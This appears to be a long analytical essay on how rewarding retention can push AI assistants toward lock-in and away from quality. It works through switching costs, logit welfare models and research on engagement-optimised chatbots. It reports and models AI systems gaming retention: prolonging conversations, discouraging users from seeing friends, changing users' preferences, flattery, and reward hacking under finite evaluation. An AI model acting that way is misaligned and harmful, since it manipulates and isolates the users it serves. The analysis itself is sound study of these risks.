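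Easier divorce also seems to change how much people invest in a marriage. In *The Impact of Divorce Laws on Marriage-Specific Capital*, Stevenson (2006) used the 1970 and 1980 censuses to study couples in their first two years of marriage. She chose newlyweds because few of their marriages had yet ended. Among longer marriages, easier divorce would have removed more of the bad ones, so the remaining couples might have looked more invested even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

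Newlyweds who could divorce unilaterally were about 10% less likely to have one spouse working while the other studied, as the medical school example would predict. They were also 6% to 8% less likely to have a child and about 8% more likely to both work full time. Unilateral divorce had no overall effect on whether they owned a home. Stevenson notes that some couples may only have postponed these investments. Her method also can't distinguish changes in how couples behaved from changes in who got married. *The Impact of Divorce Laws on the Equilibrium in the Marriage Market* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a newer paper with a similar conclusion. In that paper's model, husbands and wives cooperate less and share fewer risks when either can leave at will.

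Lower investment isn't always a loss, however. A couple who give up on medical school because neither trusts the other to stay have lost something valuable. But a wife who keeps her job instead of relying on her husband's has better alternatives if the marriage goes wrong, which can make it much easier to leave, though keeping the job may make a good marriage slightly poorer. Poor economic alternatives were one of the things that tied the women in the shelter Rusbult and Martz studied to their partners.

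### What carries over to products

The bargaining argument applies well to Ben's assistant. If Ben could export his notes, the company that makes the assistant would have to worry about losing him and might improve the product to keep him, so he could benefit from the export button even if he never used it. The Mexican evidence suggests some caution, since a company that has to let people leave might look for other ways to keep them.

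The argument that barriers to leaving protect investment applies less well to products, because marriage binds both people. The wife who pays for her husband's medical school is safer if he can't easily leave. Ben would lose his notes if he left, but the company can still raise its prices, make the assistant worse or shut it down, so the barrier doesn't protect the hours he has put in. His investment would be safe only if the company were bound too, or if he could take what he has built elsewhere. Being able to move an AI assistant's memory might even encourage him to put more into it. A company that spends a lot on setting up each new customer has a reason to want some commitment in return, but it can ask for a minimum contract, which customers can consider before they sign.

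A spouse also has interests of their own, so people can owe a spouse a kind of loyalty that they don't usually owe a note-taking app. About three quarters of the unhappy spouses that Waite and colleagues studied were married to someone who was happy with the marriage, and many had children at home. Someone who stays for their family's sake may be making a reasonable sacrifice, and it would be wrong to call them trapped simply because they would be happier elsewhere.

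Finally, legislatures write the divorce laws, and neither spouse can change them mid-marriage because the other seems likely to leave. A company, by contrast, decides whether its product has an export button and how many steps it takes to cancel. It can also run A/B tests to find the cancellation page that the fewest people complete.

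## Switching costs, and how they differ from value and from habit

Much of what makes a product hard to leave builds up through ordinary use, in addition to obvious obstacles such as a ten-step cancellation page. Economists call these obstacles switching costs, and some authors call them exit costs. According to *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005), they arise whenever a customer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it with a new one. If Ben spends ten hours teaching his assistant how he likes his letters written, and a rival assistant would need the same ten hours, those hours are a switching cost.

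### Kinds of switching cost

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes learning costs from transaction costs by whether a customer incurs them again when switching back. Someone who learns a second spreadsheet program still knows the first and can return to it without relearning it. Someone who returns rented equipment and rents from another firm must repeat the whole process to switch back. Contractual costs, such as losing frequent-flyer points, are not a loss to society as a whole, because when a passenger forfeits a free flight, the airline saves the cost of providing it. An hour spent relearning software has no such offsetting saving.

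With AI products, people can also lose data or a relationship. All five kinds fit into Rusbult's investment model:

| Kind | Example | Place in the investment model |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Closing one bank account and opening another | Makes the alternative worth less |
| Learning | Getting used to new software | Skill with the old software is an investment |
| Contractual | Losing points, or paying a fee to leave early | Points are an investment; a fee makes the alternative worth less |
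| Lost data | Ben's notes | Extrinsic investment if the data existed before, otherwise intrinsic |
| Lost relationship | A companion chatbot that knows someone's secrets | Intrinsic investment |

If Ben spent ten hours teaching his assistant and would need another ten to teach a rival, he would lose ten hours by switching, not twenty. The investment he would give up and the teaching he would have to repeat are the same loss, so adding them together counts it twice.

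Economists usually think of a switching cost as the time or money needed to rebuild something. This works for settings and skills, but nobody can rebuild a ten-year friendship by spending enough hours with a stranger. Such losses seem to matter a lot to customers. Blut, Frennea and colleagues, in *How procedural, financial and relational switching costs affect customer satisfaction*, pooled 233 effects from over 133,000 customers. Relational switching costs, which include the discomfort of breaking a bond, were more strongly associated with repeat purchases than financial or procedural ones. However, customers who would be upset to leave a firm often like it, so some of that association probably reflects satisfaction.

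### Two baselines

When people say that someone would lose something by leaving a product, they could mean that the person would give up a benefit they would never have had without it, or that the person would end up worse off than if they had never joined.

We can therefore compare leaving with two baselines. With the never-joined baseline, we check whether someone who leaves now would be worse off than if they had never used the product. With the portable baseline, we check whether they would leave if they could take everything with them and their alternatives had not been made worse. The earlier definition of lock-in uses the portable baseline.

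The verdicts can differ. Here are four users, with made-up scores for how well off each would be:

| User | Stays | Leaves now | Never joined | Leaves with everything | Leaving worse than never joining? | Locked in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | No | No |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Mei | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Omar | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Yes | No |

Ana simply has the best assistant for her. Ben closed his old note-taking account, so if he left now he would have neither the assistant nor his notes. Mei's assistant has learned her writing style over a year. She would prefer a rival if it knew her style as well, but it would have to learn her style from scratch. Omar has let his assistant do his bookkeeping for so long that he has forgotten how to do it himself. He would be in trouble without the assistant, but he would keep using it even if he still had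 the skill.

Mei is using a worse product than she would choose if she could take her history with her, so her staying is poor evidence that the product is the best one for her. This makes the portable baseline more useful for deciding what retention shows about value. The never-joined baseline is more useful for deciding whether a product has left someone worse off. By that baseline alone, Mei has nothing to complain about, since she would only lose something the assistant gave her.

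Marketing researchers have a similar distinction. *New insights in the moderating effect of switching costs* describes a classification by Jones and colleagues in which losing loyalty points or special treatment is a "positive" switching cost, because the customer forgoes benefits of the relationship. Time spent searching for a new provider is a "negative" cost, because it is an actual loss. This classification sorts costs by kind, so it doesn't capture the difference between Ben and Mei. Both would lose data, but only Ben had his before he joined.

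Both baselines require some judgement. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a first-time buyer typically faces a start-up cost at least as large as the cost of switching. So if Ben spends an evening learning to use the rival, his present assistant isn't to blame, because he would have spent the same evening if he had chosen the rival first. The portable baseline requires deciding what "everything" includes. If Ana's assistant is good at checking contracts because its maker trained a better model, she can't reasonably expect to take that ability to a rival, but she might expect to take her files and perhaps what the assistant has learned about her.

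Whether switching costs hurt a customer can also depend on whether earlier purchases are counted. In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, two identical firms compete for one customer who buys twice. Suppose each sale costs a firm $10 and switching costs the customer $4. Whichever firm makes the first sale can charge almost $14 for the second, since the rival can't profitably go below $10 and the customer would also have to pay $4 to switch. Both firms know this, so they compete for the first sale until its price falls to $6. The customer is locked in at the second purchase but pays $20 in total, the same as with no switching costs. Customers usually fare worse in real markets, and Klemperer reports that in most theoretical models switching costs raise profits and leave society worse off.

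*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the baseline matters. Developers who build on AI models pay each time a model processes a conversation's history, but they pay much less if the provider has cached it (kept a processed copy). Lu and colleagues sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had cached them and a Qwen model that hadn't. With a history of 100,000 tokens (small chunks of text), the Qwen request cost about 25 times as much as the cached DeepSeek request, but 44% less than an uncached DeepSeek request. A developer who switches therefore loses a discount they earned by staying, but pays no penalty compared with someone starting afresh.

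### When leaving is free but people keep coming back

Ben weighed his options and decided to stay because of the switching costs. Someone with a compulsive habit faces no switching costs and, on reflection, wants to leave, but keeps coming back. An export button would help Ben but not this person. Not every habit is compulsive, though. Someone who checks the weather every morning without thinking may be happy to do so.

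Kleinberg and colleagues express the conflict between a user's impulsive and forward-looking selves in four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the forward-looking self is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the forward-looking self wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

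A visit has two phases. The forward-looking self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it would like to stop, but impulse carries the user through another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes time worth *W*. So:

average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the forward-looking self doesn't open the platform at all. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the results look like this:

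| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A company can raise the average session from five items to eight by making its content interesting for longer or by making it harder to put down. Session length is the same either way, but users get four times as much benefit from the more interesting content. If the company can change only how hard the content is to put down, session length peaks exactly where users gain nothing. If it goes any further, they quit altogether, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses.

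In this model, users benefit from somewhat more moreish content if it is also sufficiently more valuable, until the wasted time outweighs the extra value.

Nobody in the model faces a switching cost, so people can have long, unrewarding sessions without being locked in. However, the model doesn't cover people who return day after day against their own judgement. If people could also open the platform on impulse, as when someone reaches for their phone on the bus, day-30 retention would have the same flaw as session length.

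Addiction combines compulsion with a switching cost. Kleinberg and colleagues note that formal models of addictive substances also include the effect of past use on future well-being, with or without the substance. For example, someone in withdrawal is worse off than if they had never started.

### Loyalty and network effects

A loyal customer stays even when leaving is free and a rival looks better on paper. People who write about AI products often treat loyalty and switching costs as the same thing. In *A CEO of AI Applications Marks a New Era of AI Competition*, Tunguz (2025) says that a model's knowledge of a user's name, code and way of working gives the user "reasons for loyalty", then compares personalisation and memory to airline reward programmes, which create switching costs. Users are loyal if they would stay even when they could take that knowledge to a rival, and locked in if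 they would leave.

It is hard to tell from purchases alone whether customers stay because of switching costs, value or habit. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of breakfast cereal in which Shum estimated from households' purchases that changing brands cost them $3.43 on average, more than the price of any brand. Picking up a different box takes no extra time or money, so most of that figure must be taste, habit or something similar. People also come to prefer products they have already chosen or been given, according to psychological research that Farrell and Klemperer mention. Customers whose tastes have changed in this way are not locked in, because they would stay even if they could leave for free, but they prefer the product partly because they joined.

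A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. If Ana's colleagues all share a workspace, she can't replace it by moving her own files, because her colleagues would still be in the old one. *The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) uses the term "Network Effect 2.0" for the way an assistant becomes more useful as it remembers more about its user. But Mei's assistant would know her writing style equally well if it had no other users, so its memory of her creates a switching cost, not a network effect.

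Some products learn both from one customer's repeated use and from many customers' pooled data. Hagiu and Wright (2023) distinguish the two in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*. In a policy article, *Data-enabled learning*, they warn that treating all such learning as an ordinary network effect leads to exaggerated claims of lock-in. The distinction also affects which remedies would work. Mei could switch as soon as she could take her history with her, but Ana would need her colleagues to move as well or the two workspaces to connect.

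### Which parts of an AI product hold users

Some switching costs are unavoidable, but companies create others on purpose. Klemperer recounts that Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that rivals' blades would not fit, while Gillette and its rivals each tried to make blades that fit the others' razors. Each company wanted customers to find it easy to join and hard to leave. With AI products, it is often harder to tell who is responsible for the switching costs.

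An assistant's memory is valuable because users don't have to keep explaining themselves. Brcic reports getting more done with shorter prompts and, for complex tasks, preferring the assistant that knew him best. The switching cost is the effort of teaching a rival the same things. Whether a user could avoid that effort depends partly on how the system stores its memory. Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, distinguish memory that another model could load from memory that training has built into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company can let users take the first kind with them, but in the paper's economic model established companies don't do this voluntarily.

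Chen and colleagues also question the idea that the memory simply belongs to the user. The user supplies the experiences and corrections, but the company builds and maintains the system that makes them useful. In their model, portability gives people more access to memories now but reduces useful memory in the long run, partly because people have less reason to keep a memory accurate when wider use of it exposes them more. This result is theoretical, and they have checked it only in a simulated economy.

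Even a company that wants to make memory portable may not fully succeed. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) found that memories stored as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, carried over well in its tests. But one search system missed 40% of what it should have retrieved, and keeping the raw history allowed recovery only when migrating in one direction. Users also have to export their data. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) acknowledges that downloading personal data is cumbersome and that most people won't bother, so a transaction cost remains even when users are entitled to their data.

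Connected accounts are less of a problem. A personal agent that can use someone's email, calendar and shopping accounts is valuable because it can do errands across all of them. The emails stay with the email provider, so a user who changes agents loses only the connections and any rules they have set up. Reconnecting the accounts is a transaction cost, and much of it comes from the other services, which each require a login and often forbid automated access.

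AI agents might lower switching costs. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that services stay closed because connections are expensive to build, because closed platforms keep users from leaving, and because terms of service restrict automated access. Agents can get around many of these barriers by translating between data formats or using a website as a person would. Scores on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for humans. A new agent could therefore do much of the reconnecting itself, although Marro and Torr warn that users could become locked into particular agent frameworks instead.

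Tuned workflows can be harder to move. Suppose a law firm spends three months adjusting its prompts until one model drafts contracts reliably. The reliable drafts are the value, and repeating the adjustments for another model is the switching cost. This cost arises because models respond differently to the same prompt, which nobody chose. But if the firm builds its workflow in a tool that can't export it, or pays for fine-tuning (extra training) of a model whose weights the provider keeps, the provider has chosen to make leaving harder. Tunguz describes Google's offer of such fine-tuning for free as a way of "locking in demand".

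With a companion chatbot, the value is the comfort and companionship it provides, and the switching cost is losing the relationship. A user could copy the persona's description and old conversations to another service, but a different model would probably behave differently. A user who would happily change companies if the persona came along unchanged is loyal to the persona but locked in to the company. They could also lose the persona by staying, because the company may change the model behind it. The never-joined baseline is hard to apply here. A user grieving the loss of the persona may be worse off for a while than someone who never met it, but they have also had months of comfort.

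Lapsed skills tie people to AI in general more than to one company. Omar would struggle to do his own bookkeeping, but any good rival could do it for him, so forgetting how doesn't make it harder for him to change assistants. He lost the skill because he chose to stop practising, not because a company made it non-portable, although the assistant's maker could have designed it to keep him involved. If he would rather do his own books and keeps using the assistant only because he has forgotten how, he is locked in to using some AI system, but not this one.

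### Psychological costs of leaving

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that when an assistant holds intimate disclosures and coping routines, the costs of leaving become "psychological as well as functional". Their premise is that one party has power over another when it controls something the other needs and can't easily get elsewhere. People who rely on an assistant to remember what they decided and promised may stop remembering these things themselves, and would then lose part of their own past if they left.

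Dorri and Zwick derive several propositions from this. One is that the more one-sided the memory is, the more people depend on the AI's memory and the less they trust their own, especially if they had little confidence to begin with. Another is that one-sided memory raises switching costs and helps leading firms keep their users, but less so where people can transfer their history. Both are plausible, but Dorri and Zwick have not tested them. Brcic suggests that changing assistants could feel like "losing a part of oneself", which is also untested.

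Brcic proposes measuring switching costs by lost productivity, psychological attachment, the time a user needs to reach the same performance on a new platform, and retention with and without memory. A company could easily run the retention comparison as an A/B test, but the result would mix value with switching costs, because memory makes an assistant both more useful and harder to leave. A better test would give both groups the same memory and let only one group transfer it to a rival assistant.

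## How rewarding retention can favour switching costs over quality

Making an assistant more useful raises retention, and so does making it harder to leave. A simple model of one user's choice shows that the first change helps the user and the second hurts them. The model also helps identify what else must be true for rewarding retention to increase lock-in.

### A model of staying and leaving

Suppose a user decides each month whether to stay with an assistant. Staying is worth *Q*, the quality of the assistant. Leaving is worth *A* − *S*, where *A* is the quality of the user's alternatives and *S* is the switching cost. Each option's worth also includes a random part for everything else that affects the choice, such as a friend recommending a rival. The user picks whichever option is worth more in total.

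Economists often assume that the random parts follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. This gives the logit model, in which the chance of staying is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*Q* − *A* + *S*)))

The user's expected welfare is the average value of whichever option they pick. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect comparisons, it is:

*W* = ln(exp(*Q*) + exp(*A* − *S*))

Bierlaire's *Forecasting* shows that a change in this quantity equals the change in consumer surplus, a common economic measure of how much people gain from what they buy.

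A small increase in each of the three quantities has these effects, per unit:

| Increase in | Effect on retention | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (*Q*) | +*p*(1 − *p*) | +*p* |
| Switching cost (*S*) | +*p*(1 − *p*) | −(1 − *p*) |
| Quality of alternatives (*A*) | −*p*(1 − *p*) | +(1 − *p*) |

Retention depends only on the total *Q* − *A* + *S*, so a small increase in switching cost raises it as much as an equal increase in quality. But better quality benefits users only if they stay, and a higher switching cost hurts them only if they leave. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) gives the general rule, the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem: as an option improves, expected welfare rises at a rate equal to the chance of choosing that option. Making someone's alternatives worse has the same effects as raising their switching cost,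 since both make leaving less attractive.

Here are four versions of an assistant, with made-up values for *Q*, *A* and *S*. On this scale, a one-unit change can raise the chance of staying from 50% to 73%.

| Version | *Q* | *A* | *S* | Retention | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 1.47 |
| Better quality | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 1.81 |
| Worse quality, harder to leave | 0.8 | 1 | 1.3 | 75% | 1.09 |
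| Portable memory | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 1.97 |

A company that chose by retention would pick the third version, even though it is the worst for users. It would see no benefit in portable memory, which is the best for them. Other numbers could give a different ranking, but these show that the version with the highest retention can have the lowest user welfare.

Portable memory adds 0.5 to both *Q* and *A* because users can take it to a rival. If they couldn't, it would raise only *Q*, and the results would match those of the "better quality" version. Making the memory portable therefore lowers the company's retention by 11 percentage points and adds another 0.16 to users' welfare. Mei, whose assistant has learned her writing style, would benefit from this portability.

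The economic model in *Beyond Provenance* predicts that portability may also make memory less useful in the long run. In this example, users would still prefer portable memory if it kept at least 68% of its value. Below that, they would be better off with the full memory locked to one product.

The model assumes that people choose what is good for them, so it leaves out compulsive use. It also changes one factor at a time, although a company whose users can easily leave may work harder on quality.

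### What else has to be true

The formulas show that a company could gain retention by making its product harder to leave. For it to actually do so because it rewards retention, five things need to hold:

1. Whether people stay depends on switching costs and alternatives as well as quality.
2. The company or its AI system can change those things.
3. The company can't tell from retention which of them it has changed.
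4. At some point, raising switching costs is a cheaper way to gain retention than raising quality.
5. The process that shapes the product gives credit for that gain.

The research on couples and on switching costs supports the claim that people stay for reasons other than quality. A new chatbot user can switch to a rival fairly easily, but a long-standing user has more to lose. According to *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), the memories that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude build up are each confined to one company's product, with no common format. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other services, covers how to send memories but not how to represent what they mean. *Memory Canonicalization* also cites research in which simply sharing memory between different underlying models made them perform worse. The argument doesn't depend on switching costs already being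 high, because in the model a small increase from zero raises retention as much as an equal improvement in quality.

A chatbot also has some influence on these things through what it writes, though this is less obvious. It can't make a rival's product worse or remove an export button, which the product team controls. But it can fail to mention a free tool that would do the job, or suggest moving more work into the app. It can also discourage someone from asking a friend for help, which over time could leave them with fewer people to ask. Finding out whether deployed chatbots do these things would require evidence from real products.

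The difficulty of telling the causes apart follows from the mathematics. As Oğuz and Bray explain, the chances of choosing each option reveal the differences in value between options, but nothing more. In the two-option case:

*Q* − *A* + *S* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Retention of 75% therefore implies a total of about 1.1. The version that is worse and harder to leave has that total, but an excellent assistant with *Q* = 2.1, *A* = 1 and no switching cost would have it too. Welfare would be 2.39 with the excellent assistant and 1.09 with the worse version.

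Besides its retention figures, a company knows when it has hidden an export button, and it can read complaints or run surveys. This information helps only if the company acts on it when the retention figures favour the opposite decision. The company may also not know what it has changed, since a new version of a model can differ from the old one in thousands of small ways that nobody listed in advance.

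The claim about cost looks the weakest, but it doesn't require switching costs to be cheaper than quality overall. AI models have been improving quickly, so a better model may be the cheapest way to keep users, and making a product harder to leave can anger customers and cause legal trouble. Even so, a sensible company starts with the cheapest improvements in quality, and each further improvement tends to cost more. Eventually the next one costs more than a small obstacle to leaving.

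For example, suppose that raising quality by *q* costs *q*² and raising the switching cost by *s* costs 2*s*², twice as much as an equal increase in quality. The cheapest way for a company to raise *Q* − *A* + *S* by 0.3 is then to add 0.2 of quality and 0.1 of switching cost. Starting from the first row of the table, welfare would rise by about 0.10, roughly half as much as if the whole 0.3 had come from quality. If the costs were swapped, the company would add 0.1 of quality and 0.2 of switching cost, and users would end up very slightly worse off.

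So rewarding retention doesn't always harm users, even when it produces some lock-in. From that starting point, a small set of changes makes users worse off only if it raises switching costs more than about 1.65 times as much as it raises quality.

Users might also foresee being locked in and refuse to join. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) include this response in a model of platforms that earn money from attention. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. A more addictive platform is less worth joining, but people who do join spend more time on it. One explanation they offer is that users judge today's use against what they are used to, so they need more time on the platform to get the same satisfaction. Users in the model understand this when they decide whether to join, which limits how addictive a platform can profitably be.

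That limit is weaker for a company that looks at day-30 retention, because people put off by a product's reputation never join and so aren't counted. The company would probably notice fewer sign-ups, but it would have to weigh them against retention. Many users can't foresee the lock-in anyway. Ben, for example, had moved a year of notes into his assistant before he found that he couldn't get them out.

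### Paying for a measure that mixes good and bad work

Employers have long had a similar problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests don't cover.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks so that a little more effort on any of them would bring the same return. If effort on one task leaves less energy for the others, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. In their example, a homeowner who hires a builder for a renovation can easily check whether the work finished on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If those unmeasured qualities are essential, the best contract pays a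 fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time. This result assumes the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

The same reasoning explains the earlier cost example, in which the company kept adding quality and switching costs until a little more of either cost the same. But while the problem with test scores is that they leave out some good teaching, the problem with retention is that it includes the effect of something harmful, switching costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that workers can sometimes improve a measure by doing things the employer doesn't want, such as manipulating the accounts. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test. Hiding an export button to raise retention is more like what that teacher did than like teaching to the test.

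Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory to AI training. In their model, a system spreads limited effort over many aspects of quality, and its developers evaluate only some of them. The system gives an unevaluated aspect a weight of (1 − λ) times its true importance, where λ is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the developers' real goal, drives the system's behaviour. If λ is 0.8, an unevaluated aspect gets a fifth of the weight its true importance warrants. They prove that the system puts too little effort into what its developers don't evaluate.

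A single overall score such as retention may not avoid this problem, even though everything about a product can affect whether people stay. Responding to a similar proposal, Wang and Huang argue that one score gives a system only one dimension of feedback, however much information went into it. They acknowledge that the damage is smaller when the evaluated and unevaluated aspects improve together. This supports using retention, since an assistant that reasons better will probably be better at many things its makers don't check. But their model includes only things worth having, so the harm it predicts is that some of them will be neglected. With switching costs, a system may also be rewarded for doing something users would rather it didn't do.

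### What different ways of optimising can discover

A harmful strategy can raise retention without any training process finding it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough ability and training would pick up that behaviour, and otherwise *hidden*. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect, perhaps because the behaviour is too hard to learn. The result therefore depends on how a company optimises as well as on what it measures.

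**Training on the next reply.** Engineers can use another message from the user as a proxy for retention and train a reward model to predict whether each of a chatbot's replies will get one. Suppose 20% of users write back after an answer that solves a problem completely, and 60% write back after an answer that leaves out a step. The reward model will score the incomplete answer higher, and training the chatbot on these scores will teach it to prolong conversations.

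*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) warns that dialogue systems may learn to ask repetitive, meaningless questions or otherwise force a conversation to continue. But training based on whether the user answers each reply has trouble discovering slower strategies, such as making someone dependent on the chatbot over several weeks, because each label covers only one reply.

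**Training on long-run rewards.** In multi-step reinforcement learning, a system also gets credit for later rewards, so it can learn to accept a lower reward now for a higher one in future. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can reward a system for changing its users. In one example, a recommender can show a man conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which counts as −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. A system that considers only the next step leaves him alone, while one that adds up the rewards over three or more steps converts him.

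Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simplified world in which a user has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first once the system has moved them to the second. If the changed user would give clearly higher long-run rewards than the unchanged user ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will change them.

The logit model illustrates the same thing for retention. Suppose a companion chatbot spends a week discouraging a user from seeing friends. The user finds this unpleasant, which lowers *Q* by 0.2 that week and cuts the user's chance of staying active from 62% to 57%. The following week *Q* recovers, but the user's friends are less available, so *A* is 0.3 lower and the user's chance of staying active rises to 69%. A system trained on one week at a time would learn to avoid this strategy. A system trained on the two-week total would gain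 from it, even though the user's welfare in the second week is 0.10 lower than before.

Having the system plan less far ahead is only a partial solution. It rules out some strategies, but Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, so a short-sighted system may use more of it. This was one reason YouTube explored training with longer horizons. A longer horizon can make the system account for the later effects of annoying users, but it can also reward the system for changing them.

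Also, if a system changes what someone wants, the model no longer gives a single figure for their welfare, because they would score the same outcome differently before and after the change. Scoring everything by the original preferences doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose client initially approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought. If the chatbot's reward depends on his initial views, it may encourage those habits even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

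Long-run retention is hard to learn from. If someone sends 300 messages in a month and then leaves, that one outcome has to serve as feedback on all 300 exchanges. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* addresses this by predicting later outcomes from many kinds of earlier user behaviour. Optimising any one kind of behaviour made the system worse, but combining them raised retention over several periods in a live A/B test. Recommender systems have a longer history of this sort of training. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* cites eleven earlier works that optimise cumulative rewards, although Pinterest's own method learns from records of what users did next. Developers can therefore train on outcomes distant enough to reward isolating or trapping users, though none of this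 shows that these systems learned to do so.

A company could select for lock-in through A/B tests even if it never trained its chatbot on long-term outcomes. For example, a team might train the chatbot only on whether each answer is good, then release whichever version has the highest day-30 retention. One version might store memories in a format that other products can't read, and another might mention rivals less often. If versions like these win the tests, the product becomes harder to leave, even though nobody designed or trained it to be.

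Krueger and colleagues tested how adding a selection step changes what a system learns. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two actions, one of which lowered its score by half a point immediately but raised it by a full point in the next round. The researchers trained agents to maximise only the current round's reward, and agents trained in the ordinary way ignored the future benefit. The researchers then added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst fifth of a group of agents with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, agents often learned to accept the immediate loss for the later gain, although the researchers had not changed the reward.

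Even without selection, agents trained on a short-sighted objective with another standard learning method still settled on choosing the long-term action 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agents' current choices tended to match their previous ones, so the method wrongly credited the current choice with a reward the previous one had produced.

A second experiment used a simulated news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues rewarded the recommender only for predicting clicks accurately. Adding selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made it change readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so the problem may not show up in weaker systems. The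 researchers built the simulation so that articles would change readers, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a real product.

An A/B test on day-30 retention is also a selection step outside the training process. Another reason it rewards slow changes is that each user must stay with one version for the whole month, so a version that makes its users more dependent also gets the credit when they return. Krueger and colleagues tried to break this link by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. A company could hardly move its users between versions this way and still measure each version's day-30 retention.

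Even people who worry about selection through A/B tests concede that it is weak. Releasing or rejecting a version provides only about one bit of information, far less than training gets from millions of labelled replies. Retention is also noisy. By a standard rule of thumb, a company with 62% retention needs around 38,000 users in each group to detect a one-point difference reliably, and around 3.8 million to detect a tenth of a point. A/B tests alone have therefore probably done little to shape how chatbots behave so far. They could matter more for the product around the chatbot, where a single change to the export or cancellation page may have a large effect, and for companies that run thousands of tests a year.

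The model gives a rough idea of how such selection would affect users. Suppose proposed changes affect quality and switching costs by small, random and unrelated amounts of the same typical size, and the company keeps every change that raises retention. On average, half of the gain in retention would come from quality and half from switching costs. At 62% retention, users would still benefit, but only about a fifth as much as if the whole gain had come from quality. At 25% retention, they would be worse off on average, because three quarters of them would leave and incur the higher switching cost. This estimate probably overstates the harm for many apps, since people who leave in the first few weeks often haven't stored anything they would mind losing.

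## What chatbots trained for continued conversation have learned

Chai Research and Meta have both published detailed accounts of optimising chatbots for engagement, and OpenAI has explained how a version of ChatGPT that did well in A/B tests turned out to flatter users. These accounts, along with some laboratory work, show fairly clearly what engagement signals reward in the short run. They show less about lock-in, because nobody measured how hard it was for users to leave.

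### Longer conversations and more return visits

Chai's app lets people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues tried to make these characters more engaging using labels taken from the conversations. Their simplest rule labelled a reply 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if the conversation ended there. They also recorded whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply, which suggests the user disliked the first one.

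They then trained a small language model, the reward model, to predict these labels. The chatbot, a version of the open model GPT-J fine-tuned on novels, stayed the same. For each message, it generated four candidate replies, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This is called best-of-N selection, here with N = 4.

To measure the effect on retention, Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users a different reward model, or none, and followed them for 30 days. These are the changes relative to the group with no reward model:

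| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that conversations up to 70% longer translate into over 30% more retention. But in the test that produced the 30% figure, conversations were only about 17% longer. The percentages are relative, so a 30% gain would take retention from 10% to 13%, not to 40%.

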